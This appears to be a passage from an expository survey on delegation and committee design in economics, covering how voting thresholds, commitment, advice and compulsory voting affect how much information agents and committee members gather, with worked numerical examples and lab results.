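The principal can also let the agent propose more than one project. Suppose a department wants to hire a candidate who is worth 10 to it and 2 to the dean, and the dean would approve that candidate half the time if the department proposed nobody else. The department then expects 5 and the dean 1. The department also knows a candidate worth 4 to it and 8 to the dean. If it proposes both, the dean can hire the department's favorite one time in six and her own favorite otherwise. The department still expects 5, so it has no reason to hide her favorite, and her expected payoff rises to 7. She has to hire the department's favorite some of the time, because otherwise the department would leave hers off the list.

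Guo and Shmaya prove that allowing two proposals keeps worst-case regret as low as allowing any number. But the dean must remain free to reject them all, because if she had to accept someone, the department would propose only its favorite.

If the principal knew how many projects the agent had, she could demand to see all of them and pick the best. Armstrong and Vickers consider this unrealistic because she rarely knows the number, and because a firm could add to its list an artificial merger that is slightly worse for everyone. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) notes that their model allows only one proposal and a yes-or-no answer to keep the mathematics manageable.

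These guarantees take the agent's projects, or the number he examines, as given. Guaranteeing the principal half the value of the best project found does little for her if the rule discourages the agent from looking. Kleinberg and Kleinberg address part of this problem in a model where both parties know the list of options, such as standard ways to structure a merger, but the agent has to pay to check whether each one is feasible. The principal can still secure at least half of what she would get by searching herself, but whether she should accept an option now depends on its value to her, the cost of checking it and the chance that it is feasible.

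Research from 2018 left open the case where the agent draws new candidates at a cost and decides when to stop. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews later research on delegated choice, including problems where constraints limit which combinations of options the parties can choose.

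## Setting a committee's voting threshold so that members investigate

A principal may also hand a decision to several agents, who investigate separately and then vote. Juries, hiring committees and company boards work roughly like this. The principal chooses how many members to appoint and how many votes a proposal needs, and both choices affect how hard the members work. As Gerardi and Yariv (2007) point out in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, jurors decide for themselves whether to pay attention to the testimony, and referees decide whether to read a paper carefully.

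### Why members free-ride

Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and everyone involved loses 1 if the verdict is wrong. Anyone who studies the case gets a signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right verdict with probability *p*, called its accuracy. If a judge decides alone and the signal's accuracy is 0.7, studying the case raises her chance of a correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is worth 0.2 to her.

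Now suppose three jurors decide by majority and each votes as his own signal suggests. A juror is pivotal, meaning his vote decides the verdict, only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. His signal then improves the verdict by 0.2, so studying the case is worth 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084 to him.

If studying the case costs 0.1, the lone judge does it, but a juror whose two colleagues have studied it does not, even though his work would be worth 0.252 to the three of them together. Like the manager in the plant example, each juror weighs the cost only against his own benefit, so he is tempted to free-ride on the others. The problem usually gets worse as the group grows. With eleven jurors and majority rule, studying is worth only 0.02 to each.

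### How the threshold changes a member's influence

The principal can change how often a juror is pivotal by changing the number of votes needed to convict. If three jurors must be unanimous to convict, each is pivotal only when the other two vote to convict. They do so with probability *p*² if the defendant is guilty and (1 − *p*)² if he is innocent, where *p* is each juror's accuracy. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, a juror is pivotal with probability ½(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.29 at an accuracy of 0.7 and ½(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41 at 0.9.

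| Votes needed to convict | Chance of being pivotal, accuracy 0.7 | Chance of being pivotal, accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 6 of 11 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| 8 of 11 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| 10 of 11 | 0.061 | 0.194 |
| 11 of 11 | 0.014 | 0.174 |

Accurate jurors seldom split evenly, so under majority rule adding one more rarely changes the verdict. When the defendant is guilty, nearly all of them vote to convict, so with a high threshold each vote can decide the verdict. Inaccurate jurors almost never all agree, so under unanimity each can assume that someone else will block the conviction anyway.

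Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) studies identical agents who gather costly information and then vote. It finds that a rule requiring a large plurality, or even unanimity, to upset the status quo can be optimal only if each agent's information is accurate enough. This holds regardless of how much the voters mind each kind of error or what information costs. An earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (2000), reports that the results also hold when the agents differ.

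For full unanimity, a short calculation shows why. Compare a jury of *n* that must be unanimous with a jury of *n* + 2 that may convict with one dissenter. In the smaller jury, a member is pivotal when all *n* − 1 others vote to convict. In the larger one, he is pivotal when exactly one of the *n* + 1 others dissents. The two extra signals, one for guilt and one for innocence, cancel out, so he has just as much at stake when he is pivotal. But the chance of being pivotal is multiplied by

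(n + 1) × p(1 − p),

because any of the *n* + 1 others may be the dissenter and the two extra signals have probability *p*(1 − *p*). If this number is 1 or more, a cost that the smaller jury would bear is one that the larger jury would bear too, and the larger jury decides better because it has two more signals. Unanimity can therefore be the best threshold only if the number is below 1. At an accuracy of 0.7 that rules it out for more than three jurors, and at 0.9 for more than ten. A unanimous jury of twelve needs an accuracy above 0.916.

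### Strategic voting and the standard of proof

So far the jurors have voted as their signals suggest, which may be a mistake under unanimity. A juror's vote then matters only if both of the others vote to convict. If each juror's signal is correct with probability 0.9 and his own points to innocence, it cancels one of theirs, and the defendant is still guilty with probability 0.9. A juror who convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence will therefore vote to convict whatever he finds. He has no reason to study the case, although his vote decides the outcome 41 percent of the time.

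Unanimity therefore motivates him only if he wants a high standard of proof. Let *Q* be the harm of convicting an innocent defendant divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one, multiplied by the odds of innocence before anyone has studied the case. A formula of Gerardi and Yariv's implies that, given everyone's signals, the jury should convict when the votes for conviction exceed the votes against by at least

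L = ln Q / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The lead *L* does not depend on the size of the jury. If three jurors each have an accuracy of 0.9, unanimity is the right standard when *Q* is between 9 and 729, and majority rule is right when *Q* is between 1/9 and 9. If their accuracy is 0.7, unanimity is right when *Q* is between 2.3 and 12.7.

A unanimous jury of twelve has a lead of twelve votes, and a jury with one dissenter has a lead of ten. Unanimity is the right standard only if a lead of ten is not enough, which, at the lowest accuracy that passes the test above, requires *Q* to be more than 20 billion. The model therefore gives almost no support for requiring a jury of twelve to be unanimous. That rule needs another justification, such as that it makes jurors listen to a dissenter. The model also assumes that jurors make independent errors, but real jurors hear the same witnesses and can all be misled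 at once.

All signals in this example are equally strong, but in practice one member may find something decisive. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains that strategic voters can do badly under unanimity because it puts all the weight on the lower tail of their signals, but the paper does not conclude that unanimity is worse in general. Presumably a veto suits a team of safety inspectors, any one of whom might find a crack in a bridge. The argument also assumes that voters work out what it means to be pivotal, which experiments with laboratory committees can test.

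### Committing to a stricter standard of evidence

Persico's principal chooses only among voting thresholds, and the best threshold also makes the most efficient use of the votes once they are in. Other rules can motivate members to investigate by using the evidence less well than the committee could. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) reviews such a result from Li (2001). In Li's model, committee members agree on their aims, and each chooses how precise his own evidence will be. The committee pools the evidence and accepts a proposal if the average exceeds a bar. If the committee leans towards accepting, it should commit to a higher bar than it will want once the evidence is in.

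Suppose four board members each score a proposal. The scores average 1 for good proposals and 0 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Good and bad proposals are equally common, and rejecting a good one costs each member 3, while accepting a bad one costs 1. With all four scores, the board does best to accept any proposal whose average score is above 0.225.

If the board raises the bar to 0.30, the expected loss with the same evidence rises by only 1.7 percent, but a little more precision (the inverse of the variance) becomes worth 15 percent more to each member. This is because a board with thin evidence will often reject good proposals at the higher bar, which is the error it minds most, and only better evidence can protect against it. Suppose each unit of precision takes the same effort, and at the old bar members gathered evidence until another unit was just worth that effort.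 At the new bar they collect 11 percent more precision, and each member's expected loss falls from 0.254 to 0.237. Once they have the better evidence, they would like to lower the bar to 0.25, so the scheme works only if they cannot lower it.

The reasoning resembles Szalay's. The board would accept without evidence, and the higher bar makes deciding on little information worse. But a small change in the bar is always worthwhile here, while Szalay's small gap is worthwhile only under a condition. The old bar was optimal, so moving it slightly does almost no harm to the decision and still strengthens the incentive to investigate. Too high a bar weakens the incentive again, and precision is worth less to each member at a bar of 0.8 than at 0.225. A board that leans towards rejecting should lower its bar instead. In this theory, "conservative" means demanding more evidence for whatever the committee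 already favors.

According to Li and Suen, larger committees should be more conservative because their members free-ride more. They suggest this may be why criminal juries, which are typically larger than civil ones, use a stricter standard of proof, and why the standard should be stricter in Britain and America than where a single judge decides. They do not test either idea. A simpler explanation for the first is that a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrong award of damages.

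### Rules that sometimes overrule the vote

In Gerardi and Yariv's model, the principal can commit to any rule that turns members' reports into a decision, including one that sometimes picks the less likely verdict. Each member can buy one signal of fixed accuracy, and nobody else sees whether he did. The principal cares only about the quality of the decision. If she always follows the evidence, she can get *n* members to investigate exactly when the *n*th member's signal improves the decision by at least its cost to him.

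Suppose each juror's signal is correct with probability 0.9, a wrong verdict of either kind does a harm of 1, and investigating costs each juror 0.025. With three jurors, the third signal raises the probability of a correct verdict by 0.072, which is more than it costs, so all three investigate. With five, each signal adds only 0.019, so they don't all investigate. Now suppose the principal commits to reversing a 3–2 verdict 7 percent of the time.

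| Rule | Do all members investigate? | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, majority | Yes | 97.2% |
| Five jurors, majority | No | 99.1% if they did |
| Five jurors, majority, with 7% of 3–2 verdicts reversed | Yes | 98.7% |

A juror who votes without investigating is wrong half of the time, which raises the chance of a 3–2 split from 8 to 20 percent. Reversing close verdicts harms every juror, so each has a reason to investigate and make a close vote less likely. When all of them investigate, close votes and reversals are rare. In this example, five jurors with reversals do better than three without them when the cost of investigating is between 0.019 and 0.043. Above 0.043, reversals have to be so frequent that they do more harm than the two extra signals do good.

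Gerardi and Yariv prove that, when information takes little enough effort to gather and more people are available than an efficient rule could motivate to gather it, the best rule always distorts some decisions. With very accurate signals, it makes errors when reports are almost evenly split, as in the example. When signals are so weak that the committee should convict only if every member reports evidence of guilt, the best rule occasionally convicts when nobody does. This discourages jurors from reporting innocence without investigating, but no court could adopt it.

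If the principal could see who had investigated, she would not need these distortions in a large committee. She could promise to follow the evidence if everyone had investigated and to act against it if anyone had not, and nobody would shirk. Li and Suen observe that committees rarely use such threats, perhaps because they cannot monitor their members well enough.

More accurate information does not always help a principal who insists on following the evidence. In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, she can motivate ten members to investigate when their accuracy is 0.85 but only four when it is 0.95, and under the best rules she can do better with the less accurate signals. In another example, the best committee size rises from 13 at an accuracy of 0.55 to 24 at 0.65, then falls to 15 at 0.75.

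### Asking members one at a time

A committee can avoid some free-riding by not asking for work that it doesn't need. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, show that when members have identical preferences, the best mechanism is for a principal to pick members at random, one at a time, and ask each to investigate and report. She doesn't tell them their position in the order or what others have reported.

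Suppose a committee has three jurors, each of whom is right with probability 0.9 if he investigates. Its designer can ask two of them and ask the third only if they disagree. The verdict is the same as under majority rule, but each juror is asked only 73 percent of the time, and he is left out only when his vote could not have mattered. For a juror who is asked, investigating raises the probability of a correct verdict by 0.072/0.727 = 0.099, compared with 0.072 if all three always investigate.

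This works only if jurors don't know their position in the order. A juror who knew that he was first would value the investigation at 0.072, while one who knew that he was third would be certain that his vote was pivotal and would value it at 0.4. If the cost is 0.09, the first juror would refuse to investigate if he knew his position, but he investigates when he might be third. Committee members who talk before doing their reading could not keep their positions secret. Gerardi and Yariv note that in this setting, too, the rule chosen in advance may be inefficient after the fact. Their own model covers groups that fix their number at the start and talk only after the reading, such as many hiring committees.

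### Size and payment

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, larger groups with independent information decide better. This need not hold when members must spend effort or money to get information. Li and Suen cite examples by Mukhopadhaya in which a larger committee under majority rule is right less often than a smaller one, because each member is less likely to investigate. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) finds that the optimal size has a limit, but that an oversized committee does little harm if it uses its information efficiently. Any committee larger than the optimum uses the available information better than one that is two members short of it.

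Paying members changes the best committee size. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) keeps majority rule fixed and lets each member choose his accuracy. If the whole population can verify the members' costs and share them equally, the best committee has one member, provided that costs rise no faster than the square of the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half. Adding members weakens each one's incentive to investigate. When accuracy is barely above one half, a member of a committee of three casts the deciding vote about half the time, so he has half of a lone decider's incentive. If costs are quadratic, he improves on guessing by half as much as a lone decider would, and the committee improves on it by only 0.75 times as much. If costs are cubic, he improves on guessing by 71 percent as much as a lone decider, and the committee by 1.06 times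 as much.

If nobody can verify costs, the principal can base payments on the margin of the vote. Gersbach and colleagues show that this can guarantee the right decision if members can fully learn the truth. The scheme needs at least three members, presumably because a single vote has no margin to reward. The published version, *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), likewise concludes that committees should be small but have more than one member.

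### Choosing members who disagree

The members of all these committees want the same thing. Members who weigh errors differently may investigate more, as Zhao (2018) shows in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*. In his model, members choose the precision of their own signals, everyone sees all the signals, and then they vote. Members investigate to prevent errors, as before, but also to reduce disagreement. Someone who strongly wants a proposal to fail, and who needs the vote of a colleague who mildly favors it, can change that colleague's mind only with evidence, so he collects more than he would need to satisfy himself.

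Zhao finds that, for a fixed voting rule, a more polarized committee gathers more information in total. The best design requires unanimity to overturn the status quo and includes one member who moderately favors the status quo and in effect decides, while all the others strongly oppose it and supply the evidence. The moderate member's preferences usually differ somewhat from the principal's, because a slight difference can make the others work harder. Ball and Gao's biased manager helped the board in a similar way.

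Unanimity works differently here than in Persico's model. All the evidence is public, so members don't have to infer anything from being pivotal, and the rule only determines whom the evidence has to convince. In Zhao's main model, the opponents therefore can't hide evidence in favor of the status quo. When members already hold private information, Li and Suen find that a principal should appoint people who are less partisan than she is, so that they share more of it. A principal who wants partisans to investigate needs a way to see the evidence they find.

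### When an outsider supplies the evidence

In Akkar's *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), a committee decides whether to enact a policy that may be good or bad. All members would enact a good policy and block a bad one, but they differ in how sure they need to be that it is good. A lobbyist who wants the policy enacted either way can publish evidence before the members investigate. Akkar proves that the best rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. No other voting rule enacts good policies more often, enacts bad ones less often, or puts a smaller burden of investigation on any member.

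Suppose the policy is good with probability 0.3, and the most demanding member enacts it without further study only if she is at least 90 percent sure. The lobbyist designs a test that good policies always pass and bad ones pass just often enough that a pass leaves her 90 percent sure. The policy then passes with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and only 5 percent of bad policies pass. If the deciding member needed to be only 60 percent sure, the lobbyist would offer a weaker test, and 29 percent of bad policies would pass. In both cases the deciding member never investigates, because the lobbyist prefers to supply the evidence rather than leave her unsure and have her look for herself.

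Persico's committee has to produce all its information itself, so giving the decision to one member would waste the others. Akkar's committee is given information by a lobbyist with an interest in the outcome. Akkar's result depends on the strong assumptions that the lobbyist can run any test he likes at no cost and commits to publishing the result even when it hurts him. Real lobbyists can often bury an unfavorable study, which leaves the demanding member with only what she can find out alone. Still, another model supports the idea that expert persuasion makes large committees less useful. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* finds that when an expert tries to persuade a committee that votes by majority, having more than five members is never strictly better, and one is enough if the expert's bias is small.

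### Choosing the size and the threshold

A principal can combine these results into a procedure. Suppose she is setting up a hiring committee and half of the applicants are suitable. Hiring an unsuitable applicant causes a loss of 3, and rejecting a suitable one causes a loss of 1. Each member who reads the file properly judges the applicant correctly with probability 0.8.

1. She first asks whether an interested outsider will provide credible evidence at no cost. If so, she can give the decision to the most demanding member. Applicants' own claims are rarely credible enough, so she goes on.
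2. She computes the lead that the votes in favor need. Here *Q* is 3 and *L* = ln 3/ln 4 = 0.79, so a committee with an odd number of members needs a lead of one vote, and an even-numbered one needs a lead of two.
3. For each size, she works out the expected loss and how much the last member reduces it. This is also what investigating is worth to each member when the others investigate.

| Members | Votes needed to hire | Expected loss | Value of investigating to each member |
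|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.208 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.044 | 0.023 |

4. She picks the largest size at which this value exceeds the cost of reading the file. If the cost is 0.06, she should appoint four people and require three votes. She must not stop at the first size that fails, because the value falls and rises as the required lead alternates between one vote and two. If she stopped at two members because a third would not read the file, her expected loss would be 0.240 instead of 0.131.
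5. She makes sure that the members expect one another to do the reading. If three of the four vote against every applicant without looking, the fourth is never pivotal and has no reason to read anything either.
6. If the result is still too poor, she can hide the order in which she consults people, pay them, or appoint members who disagree and must show their evidence. She should turn to a stricter standard, or to overruling close votes, only if she can keep to it when she later sees the evidence.

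## Keeping to the rule after the agent has reported

A restriction makes an agent investigate only if he believes that the principal will keep to it. Economists call her ability to do so commitment. Commitment is hard because a ban can influence the agent's effort only before he reports. Afterwards it can only make the decision worse, so the principal has a reason to lift it. Szalay says that letting the principal reconsider would change his analysis substantially.

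### How the ban on the medium plant comes apart

Suppose that the market study in the plant example costs the manager 5, so he does it only if the board's ban on the medium plant holds. The ban then fails in four steps:

1. The manager tells the board that he doesn't know how strong demand will be.
2. Under the ban, each side expects −7 from a small or a large plant. The medium plant would give each of them −3, so both gain 4 if the board makes an exception.
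3. The board may suspect that he never did the study, but this doesn't change which plant is best now. If he did the study and found moderate demand, an exception again gains 4 for each side, because the medium plant gives 0 and the others give −4.
4. The manager foresees the exception. He expects −3 if he skips the study and −5 if he pays for it, so he skips it. The board gets −3 instead of the −1 that a firm ban would have given it.

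The ban can still lead the manager to do the study even if he has some doubt that the board will enforce it. If he expects the board to make an exception with probability *q* whenever he asks, his expected payoff is −7 + 4*q* without the study and −1 + *q* with it, before subtracting the study's cost. The study is therefore worth 6 − 3*q* to him. At a cost of 4 he does it as long as *q* is below two thirds, and at a cost of 5 as long as *q* is below one third.

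Writing the ban into a contract between the two sides doesn't solve the problem, because a contract binds them only while at least one of them wants to enforce it, and here both want to drop the ban.

### Opposite temptations in choosing projects

A principal who sets rules for accepting proposals has the same difficulty. In Rasmusen's example, where she bans project A to get project B, she is tempted to accept A whenever the agent says he has no other project. If he expects her to give in, he always says he has nothing else, since he prefers A, and she gets 10 on average instead of 70.

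Commitment matters most when the agent has many projects. A principal who can't commit to rejecting slightly beneficial projects ends up accepting any project that doesn't harm her. In the earlier uniform example, she loses 30 percent of her payoff as a result when the agent has ten projects on average, but less than 2 percent when he has one.

If the agent has to search for a project, the principal is tempted to be too strict instead. Once he has found one of the harmful projects that the best rule allows, she would rather reject it. An agent who expects this searches less, and the principal's payoff falls from 0.154 to 0.125. Armstrong and Vickers describe work by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) on promises not to reject such projects. In that work, the principal keeps the formal right to decide, but she may choose not to veto projects that give her a low payoff, because she will deal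 with the agent again and wants him to keep searching.

### What can hold the principal to her rule

Repeated dealing can keep the board to its rule if the future loss from giving in exceeds the immediate gain. Making an exception gains the board 4 now, but if managers then stop doing studies, it loses 2 on every later plant. The board does better to refuse if its discount rate from one plant to the next is below 50 percent. A board that builds every year easily meets this condition, while one that builds every ten years needs an annual discount rate below about 4 percent.

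The lenient promise to a searching agent is harder to keep. The most harmful project it covers harms the principal by 0.62, while the promise gains her only 0.029 per proposal, so she keeps it only if her discount rate between proposals is below 4.7 percent. She can keep a less lenient promise, to accept any project that harms her by no more than 0.1, at rates up to 11 percent. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2007), too, the principal's power to commit comes from repeated dealing, and the best rule depends on how much of that power she has.

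Repeated dealing and reputation both fail to hold the principal to the rule when decisions are rare, when she is about to leave, or when later agents cannot find out that she gave in. Szalay also says that corporate culture can keep a firm to its policy, though a culture probably weakens if managers keep seeing exceptions.

Law is a firmer source of commitment. Szalay points out that nobody can change the law for each trial, so a judge can't ask for a compromise verdict. This works because the people who would gain from an exception have no power to grant one, and it fails if the law lets them waive the rule. Law is also inflexible, since a legislature has to write one rule for judges who differ in how much they care and how easily they learn.

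A third party can enforce the rule if his interests differ from the principal's. A supervisor who bore the same losses as the board would also gain 4 by allowing the medium plant, so he would be no more likely to keep to the rule. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study a principal who can choose a project or keep her money, and an agent who would rather she chose a project. They find that she can do as well as with the best binding rule by handing the decision to an intermediary who values keeping the money less than she does but more than the agent does. This does not work if she can overrule the intermediary.

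Fining the manager for choosing the middle option, instead of banning it, avoids much of the problem. Suppose he has to pay the board 3.9 if he builds the medium plant. An uninformed manager then expects −6.9 and an informed one expects −0.975, so the study is worth 5.925 to him, almost as much as under the ban. The board doesn't want to waive the fine afterwards, because it would give up 3.9 and get the same plant. The fine works only if the manager has the money and minds losing it.

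### Advice without a binding rule

A principal who cannot bind herself to a rule can keep the decision and ask the agent only for advice. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) shows that the agent may then investigate more than she would herself, even if his costs are the same.

In their model, the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of the error. The agent pays *c* for each trial, which succeeds with a probability equal to the right decision, like a survey question put to one random person. He then reports to the principal, who cannot check the report. With *n* trials and no information lost in the report, her expected loss is 1/(6(*n* + 2)).

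Suppose a trial costs 1/35. The first trial lowers the expected loss from 1/12 to 1/18, a gain of 1/36, so a principal working alone would not run it. Now suppose she expects the agent to run one trial and report a success or a failure, and she chooses 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. An agent who skips the trial must still report one or the other, so he cannot get 1/2, the best decision without a trial, and his expected loss is 1/9. The trial is now worth 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18 to him, which is more than it costs, so he runs it and her expected loss falls by a third.

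The middle option is missing here because the principal does not expect to hear that the agent found nothing. Argenziano and colleagues compare this to stock analysts' fixed scales, which run from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

The board in the plant example could do the same by keeping the decision and treating every report as a recommendation of a small or a large plant. If a manager who finds moderate demand names one of the two at random, then demand is low with probability 3/4 after a report of "small", and the board does best to build small. A manager who did no study again expects −7, and the study is worth 6 to him. However, this stops working once the board believes a manager who says outright that demand is moderate.

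A bias toward higher decisions weakens the agent's incentive to run the trial, because he loses less by skipping it and reporting a success. In the example with one trial, he stops running it once his bias exceeds 17/210, or about 0.08.

If the principal can see how many trials the agent ran, but not their results, she can threaten to ignore him if he runs too few. At a cost of 0.01 per trial, an unbiased agent left to decide for himself would run two. The threat can get him to run up to six, which halves her loss from 0.042 to 0.021. But if she demands six and he runs five, both would gain from using the results, so she would be as tempted to drop this threat as to drop a ban. Courts can carry it out more easily. American rules of evidence require an expert's testimony to rest on "sufficient facts or data", and Argenziano and colleagues note that judges typically disqualify an expert who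 falls short instead of hearing limited testimony.

The principal can't count on the extra effort, because the same model has another stable outcome in which the agent runs only as many trials as she would have run herself, and this is the outcome he likes best. Even then, advice is better for her than unrestricted delegation if his bias is small, because she doesn't bear the cost of the trials and his bias doesn't affect the decision.

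A binding ban can achieve more, because it can force decisions that the principal would not choose after hearing the evidence. Suppose she lets the agent decide but allows only the decisions 1/4 and 3/4. The trial is then worth 1/12 to an unbiased agent, compared with 1/18 when he only advises. If the trial costs 0.08, he runs it under the ban but not as an adviser, and her expected loss is 0.063 instead of 0.083.

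In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the agent chooses how finely to distinguish the possible states, and less detail costs less. Argenziano and colleagues explain that he therefore tells the principal everything he has learned, because he would never bear the cost of detail he did not intend to pass on. So he has no reason to learn details that his bias would keep him from reporting truthfully.

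### Advisers who expect the evidence to support them

An adviser can also have a reason to investigate because he disagrees with the principal about the facts. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), both want the decision that matches the facts but start with different beliefs about them. The adviser's effort determines whether he finds a piece of evidence. He can hide what he finds but cannot fake it.

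Suppose the principal expects the right decision to be 0, the adviser expects it to be 0.5, and each is uncertain with a standard deviation of 1. Successful research yields one measurement whose error also has a standard deviation of 1, so the principal moves halfway from her own estimate to the measurement. An adviser who agreed with her would value the measurement at 0.5, the reduction in variance. An adviser who disagrees also expects her uninformed decision to be off by 0.5, and expects the evidence to cut this gap to 0.25. The square of the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which adds 0.1875 to the value of research.

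The agent also has a reason to avoid reporting that he found nothing. The principal knows that he hides evidence that would move her too far from his view, so she takes an empty report as a sign that the facts are against him. If she expects him to succeed half of the time, she chooses −0.06 after such a report, which makes research worth at least 0.06 more to him. A ban also makes an empty report worse for him, but here the principal is doing what she thinks best, so she doesn't need to commit in advance.

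The drawback is that the adviser hides about a quarter of his findings, by the principal's estimate. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is still better than none. The gain disappears if she lets him decide, because he then has no one to persuade and research is worth 0.5 to him again. A principal can therefore encourage research by choosing an adviser who disagrees with her if she keeps the decision, but she needs a restriction if she delegates it.

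A difference in aims does not motivate the adviser in the same way as a difference in beliefs. An adviser who shares the principal's beliefs but always wants a decision 0.5 higher than she does still values research at 0.5. If he also believes that the facts point upwards, as above, he values it at 0.94, because he expects the evidence to support a higher decision. If he believes that the facts point upwards but wants lower decisions, he values it at only 0.44. All of this assumes that the principal can see and check the evidence he finds.

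### Advisers who favor options that look good

The adviser in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model already knows the facts, so the model leaves out the effort of gathering information and shows how a lack of commitment distorts advice. Suppose a department recommends one of two candidates to a dean, who can also keep the money. The first candidate is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the second is worth 4 or 6. Each candidate is worth the same to the dean as to the department, but only the department knows the actual values. Keeping the money is worth 5.2 to the dean and nothing to the department.

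If the department always named the better candidate, the first would be worth 7 when named and the second would be worth 5 on average, so the dean would never hire the second. The department therefore sometimes names the first candidate even though the second is better. When the first is worth 1 and the second 4, it names the first one time in three. The second candidate is then worth 5.2 on average when named, and the dean hires that candidate one time in four. Che and colleagues call this pandering. It favors the first candidate, who looks better when recommended, even though the second has the higher average value.

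| What the dean does | Her expected payoff if the money is worth 5.2 | The same, if the money is worth 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the money | 5.20 | 5.60 |
| Hears advice and then decides | 5.75 | 5.60 |
| Lets the department choose | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Commits to hire the first candidate whenever named, and the second one time in four | 6.08 | 6.23 |

The last two rows require the dean to commit to the rule. Under it, she hires the second candidate one time in four, even though keeping the money would be better for her on average. In return, the department has no reason to name the worse candidate. When the money is worth 5.6, advice alone is useless because the department would have to distort it so much that the dean would trust neither recommendation.

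Che and colleagues point out that the principal may even want to pay to remove her own alternative. A dean for whom keeping the money is worth 5.6 could gain up to 0.4 by giving up the right to keep it before she hears any advice, provided she can't reverse that decision.

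## What people do when they cannot abstain

The theory so far assumes that agents work out exactly what an investigation is worth to them. Economists have tested parts of it in laboratories, mostly with small committees whose members can buy information before they vote. Several of these experiments focus on whether members may abstain, which is the sensible default action for someone who has learned nothing.

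### Committees in which everyone must vote

Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, put 220 students in Cologne into groups of three or seven. Each group chose by majority vote between two alternatives that were equally likely to be right. Before voting, each member could pay 25 points for a private signal with an accuracy of 0.75. Every member received 200 points if the group chose correctly and nothing otherwise. Each student played 30 rounds in which members could abstain and 30 in which they had to vote, with new groups every round.

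An uninformed vote can make a group's decision worse. If one member of three has a signal and the other two abstain, the group is right 75 percent of the time. If one of those two votes at random instead, half of the time this creates a tie, which a coin toss decides, and the group is right only 62.5 percent of the time. Political scientists call this the swing voter's curse. Banning abstention therefore makes it worse to be uninformed, as in Szalay's model. But it also forces uninformed members to vote, and their random votes can cancel or outvote that of a member who gathered information.

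The table shows how the two effects combine in a group of three if members without a signal abstain when they can and otherwise vote at random.

| Colleagues who have bought a signal | Value of a signal if members may abstain | Value of a signal if everyone must vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 |
| One | 0 | 25 |
| Two | 19 | 19 |

In a group of three, banning abstention halves the value of the first signal and gives value to the second, which had none before. At a price of 25 points, theory gives no clear prediction about whether the group will buy more signals under the ban. In a group of seven, the first signal is worth 50 points if the uninformed abstain but only about 16 if they vote, so members who calculated correctly would buy nothing when they had to vote.

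The students behaved differently:

| | Three members, may abstain | Three members, must vote | Seven members, may abstain | Seven members, must vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a signal | 35% | 47% | 27% | 38% |
| Voted without a signal | 25% | 53% | 29% | 62% |
| Abstained without a signal | 40% | – | 44% | – |
| Correct group decisions | 62% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Gain per member over a group that buys nothing, in points | 15 | 26 | 25 | 28 |

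When members had to vote, they bought about a third more signals in groups of three and two fifths more in groups of seven, but the share of uninformed votes also more than doubled. Decisions clearly improved only in groups of three. The difference in groups of seven, between 66 and 69 percent correct, could be due to chance. None of the four arrangements averaged 75 percent, the accuracy a single member could have achieved by buying a signal and deciding alone.

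Groups whose members could abstain did badly partly because about 40 percent of the members without a signal voted anyway. Großer and Seebauer recalculated the results as if all the members without a signal had abstained. Groups of seven would then have been right about 74 percent of the time, and each member would have gained 42 points, compared with 28 when everyone had to vote. In groups of three, each member would have gained 22 points, less than the 26 they gained when everyone had to vote. If members bought the same number of signals, a principal with a committee of seven would do better to persuade uninformed members to abstain than to forbid abstention.

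Persuading uninformed voters to abstain may be difficult. More than half of the students voted without a signal at least once when they could have abstained, and they did not clearly learn to stop. Some may not have realized that a random vote can do harm. Others may have voted because abstaining would have shown the group that they had bought no signal. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

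The extra buying in groups of three is also less certain than it looks from the averages. It was clear only in the second half of the sessions, and purchases tended to fall over time under both rules. The published version, *The curse of uninformed voting* (2016), reports the same main pattern, including poor decisions under both rules.

Compulsion can reduce information gathering when information is expensive. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, from the research institute CGO, describes an experiment in which mandatory voting made people more likely to look up information about candidates only if doing so was cheap compared with voting. When it was expensive, mandatory voting made people less likely to look it up and more likely to vote without knowing anything about the candidates.

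Compulsion also affects how people use information they already have. In Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim's *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (2014), voters received free signals. In theory, a voter who has to vote may do best to vote against his own signal, while one who can abstain should always follow it. The experiment strongly supported both predictions.

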